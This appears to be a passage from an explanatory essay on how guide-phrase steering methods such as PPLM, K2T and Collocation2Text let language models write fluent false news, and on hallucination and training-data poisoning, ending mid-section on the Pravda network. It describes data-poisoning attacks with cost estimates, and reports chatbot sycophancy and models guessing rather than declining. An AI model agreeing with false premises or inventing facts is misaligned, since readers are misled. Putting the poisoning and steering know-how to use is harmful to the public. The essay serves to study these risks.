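# Personalised misinformation from fluent text generators, and whether positive applications justify publishing them

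## Fluent text, false text and the defence in question

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next piece of a text, which lets them write text of their own. What they write usually reads well whether or not it is true. People use them to draft news, essays and stories, and can also use them to report events that never happened or to rewrite one article for different kinds of reader. Since about 2019, researchers have published methods that give users finer control over this writing. When critics object that this control also helps people spread falsehoods, a common answer is that the methods have socially positive applications.

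Collocation2Text, from June 2022, is one of these methods. S. V. Vychegzhanin and E. V. Kotelnikov presented it at Dialogue, a Russian conference on computational linguistics, and their abstract appears in the conference's online volume, Dialog-21's *Сборник 2022* (2022). A language model can continue an opening line fluently, but the story may wander, and existing remedies required a purpose-built collection of texts and a slow extra round of training. Collocation2Text steers an already trained model while it writes, without further training, an approach known as plug-and-play control. The user chooses a guide phrase, which can be a single word or a collocation (words that habitually go together), and the method steers the story towards it. A second model helps keep the transition smooth. Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov tried the method on news articles and reported fluent texts that moved coherently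 from one chosen phrase to the next.

The method works the same way whether the guide phrase is true or false. Suppose the opening line is about a village vegetable fair and the guide phrase is "blue pumpkin". A successful run produces a readable report of the fair in which a blue pumpkin fits naturally. A children's author or a teacher preparing a reading exercise could use that text, but so could someone trying to convince the neighbouring village that the pumpkin was real.

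### How a language model writes

*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two models inside Collocation2Text, ruGPT-3 and ruRoBERTa, were made. Both were pre-trained, meaning that in a long first stage each processed a huge body of text and adjusted its parameters (the numbers inside it) to get better at a prediction task. ruGPT-3 learned to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its 450 gigabytes of pre-training data came from Russian and English Wikipedia, news outlets such as Lenta and Interfax, books, and the Russian web. The largest version has 760 million parameters and took 16 days to train on 128 graphics processors. ruRoBERTa trained on 250 gigabytes and learned to fill in words that the trainers had hidden, so it uses the text on both sides of a gap.

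After pre-training, a model like ruGPT-3 writes text one token at a time. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 for ruGPT-3. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After the words "The vegetable fair opened on", a model might give "Saturday" 40 per cent, "Friday" 25 per cent and "blue" almost zero. Plug-and-play control changes these probabilities before a token is picked, without changing the model's parameters. In Collocation2Text, ruRoBERTa supplies the corrections.

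No step in the loop checks when the fair opened. Pre-training had no such step either. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it pushes the parameters towards a high value of

$$\sum_{t} \log \hat p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. A model raises this score a great deal by getting grammar right, because grammar bears on every sentence in the data. It gains very little from the date of one fair.

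Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this observation into a theorem. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a confident, plausible falsehood from a model. They assume the most favourable case, pre-training data with no errors in it at all, and divide all plausible texts into a valid set $V$ and an erroneous set $E$. Any language model can then serve as a crude judge of validity: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid text and half random errors, and prove that

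$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The left side is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of the mixture that the judge sorts wrongly, and $\delta$ is a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which pre-training tends to keep small. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny as well, because each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a model sorts a tenth of such statements wrongly, roughly a fifth or more of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

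Models learn spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of birthdays occur exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals occur repeatedly. News stories are full of facts that, like birthdays, follow no pattern, such as who was there, how many came and what the judge said. The result is directly relevant to Collocation2Text, which uses the pre-trained ruGPT-3 without further training. ruGPT-3 also learned from ordinary web text, which is much less accurate than the error-free data the theorem assumes.

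Further training reduces these errors in the models behind today's chatbots but doesn't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing and give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

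A sample from an older steering method shows that text can become more fluent without becoming more accurate. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes steering a model towards science and having it continue a text headed "The potato chip experiment". Steering the model at every token made it repeat the word "experiment" over and over. Steering it only for the first 20 tokens produced a fluent but false definition, according to which the chip experiment measures how easily food is "converted into a drug".

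### Three routes to a false article

A false report of the vegetable fair can come from model error, a falsehood the user supplies, or a falsehood someone has planted in the data.

A model can produce false text without anyone intending it. A villager might ask for a report of a real fair and get one that names a winner who does not exist. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) class this as unintentional generation and note that the invented details tend to be dates, names, addresses, numbers and quotations. Readers rarely check those details, which also make the text look like reporting. The model may also repeat a mistake that a website made in good faith. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the study by Kalai and colleagues, acknowledges that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths".

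Sometimes the falsehood comes from the user's request. Chen and Shu call the result intentional if the user knows what they are doing, and their examples range from a simple request for something false to a request to expand one misleading sentence into a full article. But the user may also believe the false claim. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates errors caused by a misleading prompt from errors that arise inside the model, and many of the first kind come from users who are honestly mistaken. Chat models may make this worse. Developers train them on human feedback to be helpful and follow instructions, and according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, the same training produces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. The model is then less likely to object to a false premise.

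Someone can plant a story in a model without ever touching it, by putting up a few dozen web pages about the blue pumpkin and waiting for the next collection of pre-training data. If the pages get in, the model learns them like any other text, and a later user who asks an honest question receives the planted story. Any model that learns from web pages, including ruGPT-3, is in principle open to this, though it would take experiments to find out how many pages are needed.

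These routes often combine in one article. If a user steers a model towards the blue pumpkin, the user supplies that falsehood, but the model invents the farmer's name, the weight and the delighted quotation, and the user may not notice them. This mixture makes it harder to say who is to blame, because with pure model error nobody knows that the text is false, and with planted data the only person who knows is not in the conversation.

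### Misinformation, disinformation, tailoring

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. The same article can be either. The villager who posts a hallucinated report of the fair in good faith has spread misinformation, and a rival who recognises the error and reposts it to embarrass the organisers has turned it into disinformation. The definition includes misleading content because an article can mislead using only true sentences, for example by cherry-picking, which Chen and Shu count as a type of misinformation.

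Tailoring a message means adapting it to what the writer knows or guesses about the reader, whether or not the message is true. Doctors do it when they explain a diagnosis, and language models do it on request. For *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), researchers had models write very short stories on a set topic, in simple words for a fifth-grade reader and in no more than about 500 words. Often the user gives the model a persona, a short description of a type of reader, such as a retired gardener who distrusts the council. Personalised misinformation is a false message that is well adapted to its reader. For example, the gardener might read that the council hid a pumpkin, while the gardener's grandchild reads a funny story about the same false claim.

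### The positive-applications defence

Work is dual use when people do it for good ends but others can use it for harm. Almost any method for controlling generated text is dual use, so researchers need some reason to publish one. The positive-applications defence is that they may publish because the method's socially positive uses outweigh its misuse.

The strongest version of the defence goes roughly as follows. Steering is a general tool, and its benefits are easy to find. Deceivers gain little from it, since lying has never depended on software and anyone with money can hire writers. A small newsroom gains much more, as does a teacher working in a language that the large laboratories neglect. Neither would have the method if its inventors had kept it to themselves, and the people who build detectors for machine-written text would have nothing to practise on. Anyone who then uses the method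 to deceive has chosen to do so and bears the blame.

This defence contains four claims, which can be accepted or rejected separately. The claim that the good uses are real is the easiest to support. Kotelnikov also wrote a paper with Fishcheva, Osadchiy and Bochenina, in the same Dialogue volume, on generating arguments about economics with ruGPT-3. They propose it for business meetings, political debates, dialogue systems and student essays, and their extra training raised the accuracy of the arguments from 42.5 to 63.2 per cent. *Automatic Generation of News Headlines Using RuGPT-3 Neural Network* concerns headlines for news agencies that compete on speed. *Plug-and-Blend* (2021) presents plug-and-play control for people who write stories with a machine. The 2022 conference also ran a contest in detecting machine-written Russian, the kind of contest that needs text generators. It used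 texts from 13 models and one human source, and drew 30 entries for the basic task of telling human from machine. Still, whether a tool for political debates is put to good use depends on who has it.

Showing that these uses outweigh the harm requires an estimate of the harm and a way to compare it with the benefits, which a list of applications cannot provide.

Another claim is that publication is necessary. Zmitrovich and colleagues argue for openness in general terms. They say that most language models serve English, which holds back work in other languages, and that access to model weights lets the community speed up research and build practical products. They released 13 Russian models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them. Even if the good uses need the research, they may not need that much openness.

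The last claim, about fault, is close to a position taken by the makers of ruGPT-3. Zmitrovich and colleagues write that their research "should not be involved in" creating content that affects people's wellbeing, and they name disinformation. They also ask developers to run safety evaluations before deploying the models. *GigaChat Family* (2025), on a later family of Russian models, includes a shorter statement of the same kind. Such statements express the makers' disapproval, but the MIT licence on the earlier models attaches no such condition. The claim about fault also differs from the other three because a researcher could be blameless for a particular deception and still have made a poor decision in publishing.

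### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2022, making a model write towards a chosen phrase required a special method. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021) raised the scores of the guide words and of words with similar meanings, and Collocation2Text added a second model. These methods change the scores a model outputs at each token, so the user needs a model that exposes those scores and enough programming skill to change them.

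Within two years most of that apparatus had become unnecessary for ordinary purposes. Chen and Shu showed in 2023 that plain instructions to ChatGPT could produce many types of misinformation on many subjects. In 2024 Ermolaeva, Shakhmatova and colleagues, in *How to tame your plotline*, controlled the stages of an interactive fairy tale through the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation begins. Alena Fenogenova, one of the makers of ruGPT-3, was on that team. By 2025 anyone with a Telegram account could write to GigaChat in Russian. In 2026 a person who wants to add a blue pumpkin to a report on a fair can ask a public model to do it.

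The change affects the defence by altering a publication's marginal benefit and marginal harm, which are the good and the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. Collocation2Text adds little of either for someone starting out today, because instructing a model does nearly the same job with less trouble. Both were larger in June 2022, especially in Russian, where fewer models existed and ways to control them without training were harder to find. A guide-phrase method is still distinctive in 2026 because it runs on open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and use on their own machine, so no company can refuse a user's requests or notice a pattern in them.

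## How guide phrases steer a generated news story

Before models followed plain instructions well enough, researchers steered a trained model by intervening as it generated each token. PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* in 2019, changes the model's internal state before the model computes its probabilities. Keyword2Text (K2T), presented in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* in 2021, changes only the scores the model outputs. Collocation2Text followed in 2022 and uses a second model to decide which scores to change.

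### PPLM: pushing the internal state

As a language model writes, it stores numerical information about the text so far and computes the next token's probabilities from that store, which the PPLM researchers call the history. PPLM nudges the history. To do so it needs a tiny extra model that estimates how well the text fits a chosen topic or tone. For a topic, a list of words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ is enough, and the estimate is

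$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i} p_{t+1}[w_i],$$

where $a$ is the topic, $x$ is the text and $p_{t+1}[w_i]$ is the probability that the language model currently gives to the listed word $w_i$ as its next token. The estimate is high when the model is about to use a word from the list. For tone, the researchers trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews.

At each token the program runs the language model and computes this estimate. It then works backwards to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the history would raise the estimate fastest, and moves the history a short way in that direction:

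$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) \rVert^{\gamma}} .$$

Here $H_t$ is the history, $\Delta H_t$ is the change so far, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\gamma$ evens out large and small gradients. The program repeats this update three to ten times. The language model then computes new probabilities from the altered history, and the program picks a token.

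Pushing in this direction alone soon produces odd text that scores well. PPLM therefore keeps the text closer to what the unsteered model would write. It applies a penalty that grows as the steered probabilities move away from the original ones, and it picks each token from a blend of the two, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the steered set.

The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with seven topics and 20 opening phrases. Human judges rated 11.1 per cent of the unsteered samples as on topic. When the program steered the text and kept the best of several attempts, the share was 51.7 per cent, while average fluency on a five-point scale fell only from 3.60 to 3.52. Keeping the best of several attempts without steering raised the share only to 15.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from the steering. When they steered tone instead, the share of samples with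 the right sentiment rose from 19.3 to 73.7 per cent, but fluency fell further, from 3.54 to 3.29.

The published samples give an idea of how tone affects the facts of a generated story. The researchers specified only a two-word opening and a tone, and GPT-2 generated the rest. With the opening "The country" and a negative tone, it wrote that a prison system was making prisoners use a trash dump as a toilet, and cited an unnamed prison official. With the opening "The chicken" and the same tone, it went from "chickenpox" to a warning about one of the worst flu seasons on record.

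### K2T: raising the score of related words

PPLM makes a topic more likely but cannot promise that a particular word will appear. K2T can. At each step it adds a bonus to the score of every candidate token:

$$\text{score}'(y_t, w \mid y_{<t}) = \text{score}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \cdot \max\bigl(0, \cos(\gamma(y_t), \gamma(w))\bigr).$$

The candidate is $y_t$, the text so far is $y_{<t}$ and the guide word is $w$. The ordinary score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the candidate. The function $\gamma$ turns a word into a list of numbers. K2T takes these lists from GloVe, a ready-made table in which words from similar contexts have similar numbers. The cosine between the candidate's list and the guide word's list is 1 if the candidate is the guide word, high if the two are closely related and around 0 if they are unrelated. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of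 the steering.

Boosting words related to the guide words makes the guide words themselves more likely to appear. In a test with a weight of 10, a version that boosted only the exact guide words got 52.0 per cent of them into the text. Boosting related words as well raised this to 72.6 per cent, with no loss of fluency. The related words steer the story towards contexts where the guide word fits, and the word then appears more or less on its own.

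That test was deliberately hard. GPT-2 had to write 90 tokens containing five common English words with no connection to one another. The K2T researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a separate language model gives the text a low probability, and repetition by the share of four-word sequences that recur. With relatives included, the results were:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Guide words that appeared | Perplexity (lower is better) | Repetition |
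|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |

Light steering improves fluency slightly, perhaps because it keeps the text on one subject. Beyond that, stronger steering gives more control but reduces fluency. At a weight of 20, each token is on average a third as probable as it would be without steering.

To guarantee the word without using a heavy weight throughout, K2T starts low and lets the weight grow:

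$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 \, e^{c\,s_t}, \qquad s_t = \frac{t-t_n}{L_t-t_n} .$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $c$ sets how steeply the weight climbs. The fraction $s_t$ measures how much of the available room the text has used. It rises from 0 at step $t_n$, where the last guide word appeared, towards 1 at step $L_t$, which is the maximum length of the text minus the number of guide words still missing. At that point the remaining space is only just long enough for the missing words, so the weight becomes infinite and the program inserts them regardless of the surrounding sentence. The program also discards any token that would end the text before all the guide words are in. With this schedule and a starting weight of 5, every guide word appeared, and the text had a perplexity of 58.4 and a repetition of 3.5 per cent.

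### A bridge and the word "disaster"

Suppose someone gives a model the opening "On Saturday the new footbridge" and the guide word "disaster", and, for simplicity, that the model considers only three next words. It converts their scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 become about 57, 35 and 8 per cent. K2T then increases each score by 5 times the word's similarity to "disaster".

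| Next word | Model's score | Similarity to "disaster" | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 57% | 21% |
| closed | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 35% | 21% |
| collapsed | 0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 8% | 58% |

"Collapsed" has gone from the least likely word to the most likely. A weight of 2 would have raised its probability to only about 21 per cent, and a weight of 10 to about 95 per cent.

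The numbers in the table are the same whether the bridge opened on Saturday or fell into the river. The model's score depends on the words so far and on what tended to follow such words in its training data. The similarity depends on the contexts in which people use "collapsed" and "disaster", and the user chooses the weight. The calculation uses nothing else, so it cannot reflect what happened to the bridge. Setting the weight to zero does not help, since "opened" then ranks first, at 57 per cent, even if the bridge fell. PPLM also has no check on whether the story is true, since one of its terms rewards fit with the topic and the others reward closeness to the unsteered model.

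### Collocation2Text: leading up to a phrase

K2T scores each candidate word by itself, without checking whether a sentence that begins with that word can lead naturally to the guide word. As a result, the transition can be awkward. Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov designed Collocation2Text to address this problem.

ruGPT-3 does the writing. ruRoBERTa, which can use the text on both sides of a gap, treats the next token as a gap between the story so far and the phrase that lies ahead. When a candidate fits the gap well, the method raises its probability in ruGPT-3's output, and when it fits badly the method lowers it. Say the guide phrase is "the collapse of the footbridge". After "On Saturday the new footbridge", the word "gleamed" goes well with what came before but leads away from a collapse, whereas "swayed" suits both sides. The second model would favour "swayed". A sentence or two later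 the collapse arrives as the outcome of a story that was already heading there.

The user can also choose a collocation, which can commit the text to a false claim more easily than a single word can. "The opening passed off without disaster" contains K2T's guide word and may well be true. But "the collapse of the footbridge" presupposes that the footbridge collapsed, even in a denial such as "The collapse of the footbridge was not the council's fault".

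### What the model adds to the user's falsehood

Once a phrase like that is in the text, the model predicts each later token as part of a story in which the bridge has fallen. News reports of collapses in its training data go on to give the place and time, the people on the bridge, the engineers' suspected cause and the mayor's condolences, so the model produces these details too. Because the bridge is still standing, any cause or witness it gives is invented. The model adds the place, the rusted bolt and the grieving mayor to the user's five false words.

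The K2T researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that such control could produce misinformation. The stories they published show how readily a model invents details, even when the guide words are harmless. The researchers drew five words at random from a list of common vocabulary ("search", "major", "string", "cost" and "village"), and GPT-2 wrote about cost-cutting by the government of Ontario. In the story, a village lowers its pension contribution from 7.5 to 6.9 per cent, saving 80 million dollars in a year.

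In another test, GPT-2 received the first 30 words of a real news article and some keywords from the rest of it, with all names removed, and had to write its own version. One article concerned Egypt's constitution in the spring of 2011, and its keywords included "resignation". The journalist had been writing about President Mubarak, who resigned that February. GPT-2 wrote instead that President Mohammed Morsi resigned in July 2011, although Morsi did not take office until 2012. The keyword was accurate, but it didn't specify who had resigned, so GPT-2 could build a false story around it. Similarly, where another article quoted a film producer's real comments on a sequel, GPT-2 wrote a different, equally cheerful quotation containing the required words "carry", "fresh" and "audience".

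Steering sometimes produces awkward phrases. A generated article on oil taxes in Alaska had to include the word "message", and its last sentence calls the state the home of the "world's largest crude oil messageboard". An article about radiation testing had to include "consumers", and it describes a protection system called "E consumers". A reader who notices such a phrase has a reason to doubt the whole article. Collocation2Text is designed to avoid these phrases. If it works as intended, a false claim no longer stands out from the text around it, and the invented details before it prepare the reader for it. In the bridge story, those details are the swaying and the worried onlookers, which come before the collapse.

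The extra detail might still help an editor, because each name and figure is one more thing to look up. But readers who check nothing lose their most visible warning sign when an article reads smoothly. Measuring how much this affects belief would take experiments on readers, which the steering papers do not include.

### What the tests measured

The researchers tested control over the text and the quality of the writing. The PPLM researchers measured whether a text matched the topic or tone, how fluent people found it, how predictable it was and how varied its wording was. The K2T researchers counted guide words and measured perplexity and repetition. Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov judged their method by the fluency of its news articles and the coherence of the path between phrases.

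Perplexity deserves a closer look because it sounds like a general grade. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Bigr),$$

which is the pre-training score with its sign reversed, averaged over the tokens and put through an exponential. It therefore responds to facts as weakly as pre-training does. In K2T's news test, the journalists' own articles had a perplexity of 15.2, GPT-2's unsteered versions 8.8 and the steered versions 12.5. By this measure the real reporting was the worst of the three, presumably because real events are less predictable than GPT-2's guesses about them.

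The K2T researchers also ran three surveys, each with 30 evaluators, who scored the news articles from 1 to 7 on fluency, naturalness, consistency and overall quality without knowing where any article came from. The journalists' articles scored higher, but by less than 0.6 points on each measure. Steering did not make GPT-2's articles worse. The paper's results section reports that it significantly improved consistency and overall quality, but the conclusion reports no difference. "Consistency" here meant that a text did not contradict itself, so an article that names the wrong president throughout can get full marks for it. Each evaluator also saw only one version of a story, so none could compare it with the original.

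The same habits persist in newer work. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) re-tested 12 methods, including PPLM, with the same data and scoring. Most did worse than their inventors had reported. Because perplexity penalises good but unusual sentences, the study replaced it with a measure that allows for rare words, and this changed the rankings almost completely. The comparison is much fairer, but it still measures diversity, fluency and control, and it counts a keyword as a success if it appears.

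These measures are reasonable for fiction, such as the story writing K2T uses as its running example, because stories don't have to be factually accurate. But the researchers used the same measures when they tested their methods on news, where a false article is a failure. To measure accuracy, they would have needed something to compare the text with, such as a list of what happened at the bridge. Without that, an article can earn top marks by including every guide phrase and reading well, even if everything in it is false. High scores for a guide-phrase method are therefore evidence that it will fit a false phrase into an article as smoothly as a true one.

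### From steering to instructions

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, survey the whole field and give a single formula for it. If $C$ stands for whatever the user wants of the text, then

$$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C).$$

Developers can build $C$ into a model by further training. Users can add it while the model writes, either by altering the computation, as K2T and Collocation2Text do, or by writing it as an instruction. In every case, $C$ influences each token the model chooses, whether or not $C$ is true. Liang and colleagues treat control as a separate dimension from a model's knowledge. They say that models writing news must avoid misleading content, but that controlling sentiment does not require a model to prioritise factual accuracy.

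By 2024, written instructions had become the strongest of these options on capable models. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compared them with older steering methods on models trained to follow instructions, and found that instructions gave better control and fluency in every task. The best methods came close to human writers on toxicity, sentiment and topic, and equalled or beat them on excitement and sensationalism. Counting was much harder, and some methods failed every time when the text had to contain exactly two verbs. Including a false phrase in a news story is a requirement about content, though, and involves no counting.

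Lorandi and Belz's results are more mixed. A plain instruction to LLaMa 2, an open model from 2023, produced the right sentiment in 90.7 per cent of texts, against 73.8 per cent for PPLM. PPLM did better on topic, at 72.1 per cent against 55.6 per cent, but Lorandi and Belz could match its word lists to only one of their four topics, science and technology, on which every method did best. PPLM was also steering GPT-2, a much older model, so these figures compare whole systems, not just steering methods. The 2024 study tested the methods on the same models, so it is the better guide to whether steering still adds anything.

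Models given instructions often left out required words. In the same tests, LLaMa 2 included at least one of four required keywords in 89.8 per cent of texts and all four in 27.6 per cent. Controllable BART, which was trained to insert keywords, included all four every time. The instructed models date from 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so the gap is probably much smaller in 2026.

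A chat model instructed to write about a collapse can answer that it knows of none, or write the story and label it as fiction, if its developers have trained it to do so. K2T does not allow such an answer. Its rising weight forces the guide word into the text, and the program does not let the text end until the word has appeared.

The older methods are still useful where an instruction is not enough or not possible. A program that must include an exact word can force it in during decoding instead of asking the model for it and checking the output. Small models such as GPT-2 follow instructions poorly, but steering works on them because it needs only their probabilities. Researchers also still use PPLM as a standard baseline for new methods.

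## How false content comes through from training data

A model can write a false article even when the user supplies no false information. Suppose the editor of a village newsletter gives a chatbot three accurate notes about the new footbridge and asks for a short news report. Anything the chatbot adds to those notes comes from its training or, if it can search the web, from pages it retrieves. The additions may include common misconceptions, plausible guesses, outdated facts or stories that someone planted.

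### Common misconceptions

The web contains many misconceptions. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true, so a page that repeats a myth counts as much as one that corrects it. Where the myth is more common than the correction, the model learns to give the myth a higher probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this "garbage in, garbage out" and cites several experiments in which models repeated errors from their training data.

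More training data can help a model with facts it gets wrong because they are rare, such as people's birthdays. But myths are common on the web, so adding more web text also adds more copies of them.

Models also tend to expand on what they repeat. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 review, they often supply causes and scientific-sounding language for false claims about vaccines or cancer treatments. The resulting article can make a better case for a remedy than the websites the model learned from.

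*Why Language Models Hallucinate* credits further training, often on human feedback, with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' output. Raters can recognise a famous myth, but few would notice the wrong opening date for a footbridge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that optimising for raters' preferences may encourage answers that merely sound plausible.

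### Missing facts and the form of a news article

When a model lacks a fact, it usually makes up a plausible one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong answer, all plausible for a computer scientist.

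Models are fairly unlikely to misstate facts that recur in their training data, such as capitals. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) also found no statistical reason for a pre-trained model to get arithmetic wrong. Local news is among the subjects models are most likely to get wrong, and events after training ended do not appear in the data at all.

The form of a news article makes matters worse because it needs the facts that the model lacks. In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 further on 30,000 news articles, then gave it a headline and a role for each sentence, such as main event, previous event, evaluation or expectation. One headline was about a Belarusian food retailer's plan to sell shares abroad. GPT-2 wrote about a company in Finland, credited the story to the Associated Press and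 reported that about 300 Finnish companies had applied to list in New York. For an evaluation sentence, it quoted one Michael Vakilainen, "an independent analyst who has tracked the company since 2008".

None of this was in the headline. Newspapers attribute evaluations to people with names and jobs. A reporter who has no analyst to quote can call one or leave the paragraph out. GPT-2 could only predict likely text, and a quotation in a business story is likely to be followed by an analyst's name. Newer models would at least keep the company in Belarus, but they learned the same form from the same kind of articles.

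Each required detail is also another chance of error. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets any one detail right 95 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent. An article with 15 details is then entirely correct with probability

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46,$$

so more than half of such articles contain at least one false statement. A general essay on why villages build footbridges needs far fewer names and dates, and the same model would make fewer mistakes in it.

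In 2023, Chen and Shu asked ChatGPT a hundred times for a piece of news without saying what it should be about. ChatGPT complied every time, since nothing in such a request suggests harm. Ten evaluators recognised only 9.6 per cent of the results as false, compared with 40.7 per cent of false stories written by people. This was the extreme case, because the model had to supply every fact. The newsletter editor's request for 400 words from three notes leaves the model fewer facts to supply, but still a good many.

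### Facts that have gone out of date

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends. If its training data includes a page announcing that a footbridge will open in May, the model can keep writing that it will open in May long after the bridge has opened. Old facts are also better documented than new ones. When a village has had one mayor for twelve years and another for two months, most pages name the old one, so the model gives the old name a higher probability even if the training data includes the change.

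Developers' main remedy has been web search. The chatbot retrieves current pages and adds their text to the user's question before the model answers. This helps a great deal, but the model does not always follow the retrieved text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a 2023 experiment on whether one statement follows from another. Models sometimes relied on whether a statement had appeared in their pre-training data instead of on the premise they were given. A chatbot that did the same could retrieve a report of the bridge's opening and still describe the bridge as unfinished.

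Search has also changed the errors that chatbots make. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, regularly questions the leading chatbots about false stories. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated the falsehood in 18 per cent of answers in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. *Chotbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), published by beSpacific, reported that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same year, and quoted NewsGuard's explanation that chatbots had become more willing to answer everything. The Decoder, a German news site on AI, reported that web search, meant to fix outdated answers, had led chatbots to unreliable pages. Some chatbots confused Russian propaganda sites with the century-old newspapers whose names the sites imitated. NewsGuard did not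 count outdated facts separately, so its figures do not measure how far search reduced them.

A false page can make a chatbot's answers much less accurate once the chatbot has retrieved it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three open models questions on facts, common sense and moral judgment, and added a short passage to each question. Relevant false passages lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by 6 points at most, and relevant true ones raised it. The effect of a false passage was similar whether it read like propaganda, clickbait or a plain statement of fact. When three copies of a model debated and voted on an answer, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points.

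### Planted text

Data poisoning means planting false text in the data a model will learn from. Alber and colleagues tested it on medical subjects in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of training text, by adding false medical articles written by a language model. NYU Langone, the New York hospital where they did the work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

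*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that, at the same level of poisoning, more than 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The increase is the more useful figure because a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes. The poisoned models scored much the same as the clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

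TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a larger model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. The articles would total 20 million tokens, or about 500 each.

Planted text can matter even at one token in 100,000 because it all concerns a few subjects, so it can be a large part of what the collection contains about one treatment. For an invented subject such as the blue pumpkin, the model would have only the planted pages to learn from.

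A model learns planted text like any other, so the experiment also gives some idea of how easily ordinary errors come through. It does not show how often attackers succeed in practice, because the researchers put the articles straight into the data, while a real attacker would have to get them collected and past the developer's filters. The researchers also designed the prompts to draw out the harmful answers.

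The team also tried a defence that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful output, and 81.3 per cent of what it flagged was harmful. Such a check suits medicine, where the relationship between a drug and a disease stays the same for years and experts have written it down, but nobody keeps a comparable database of recent local events.

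### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected planting of false content in training data involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, puts the network at more than 190 sites and its output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder cited an estimate that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

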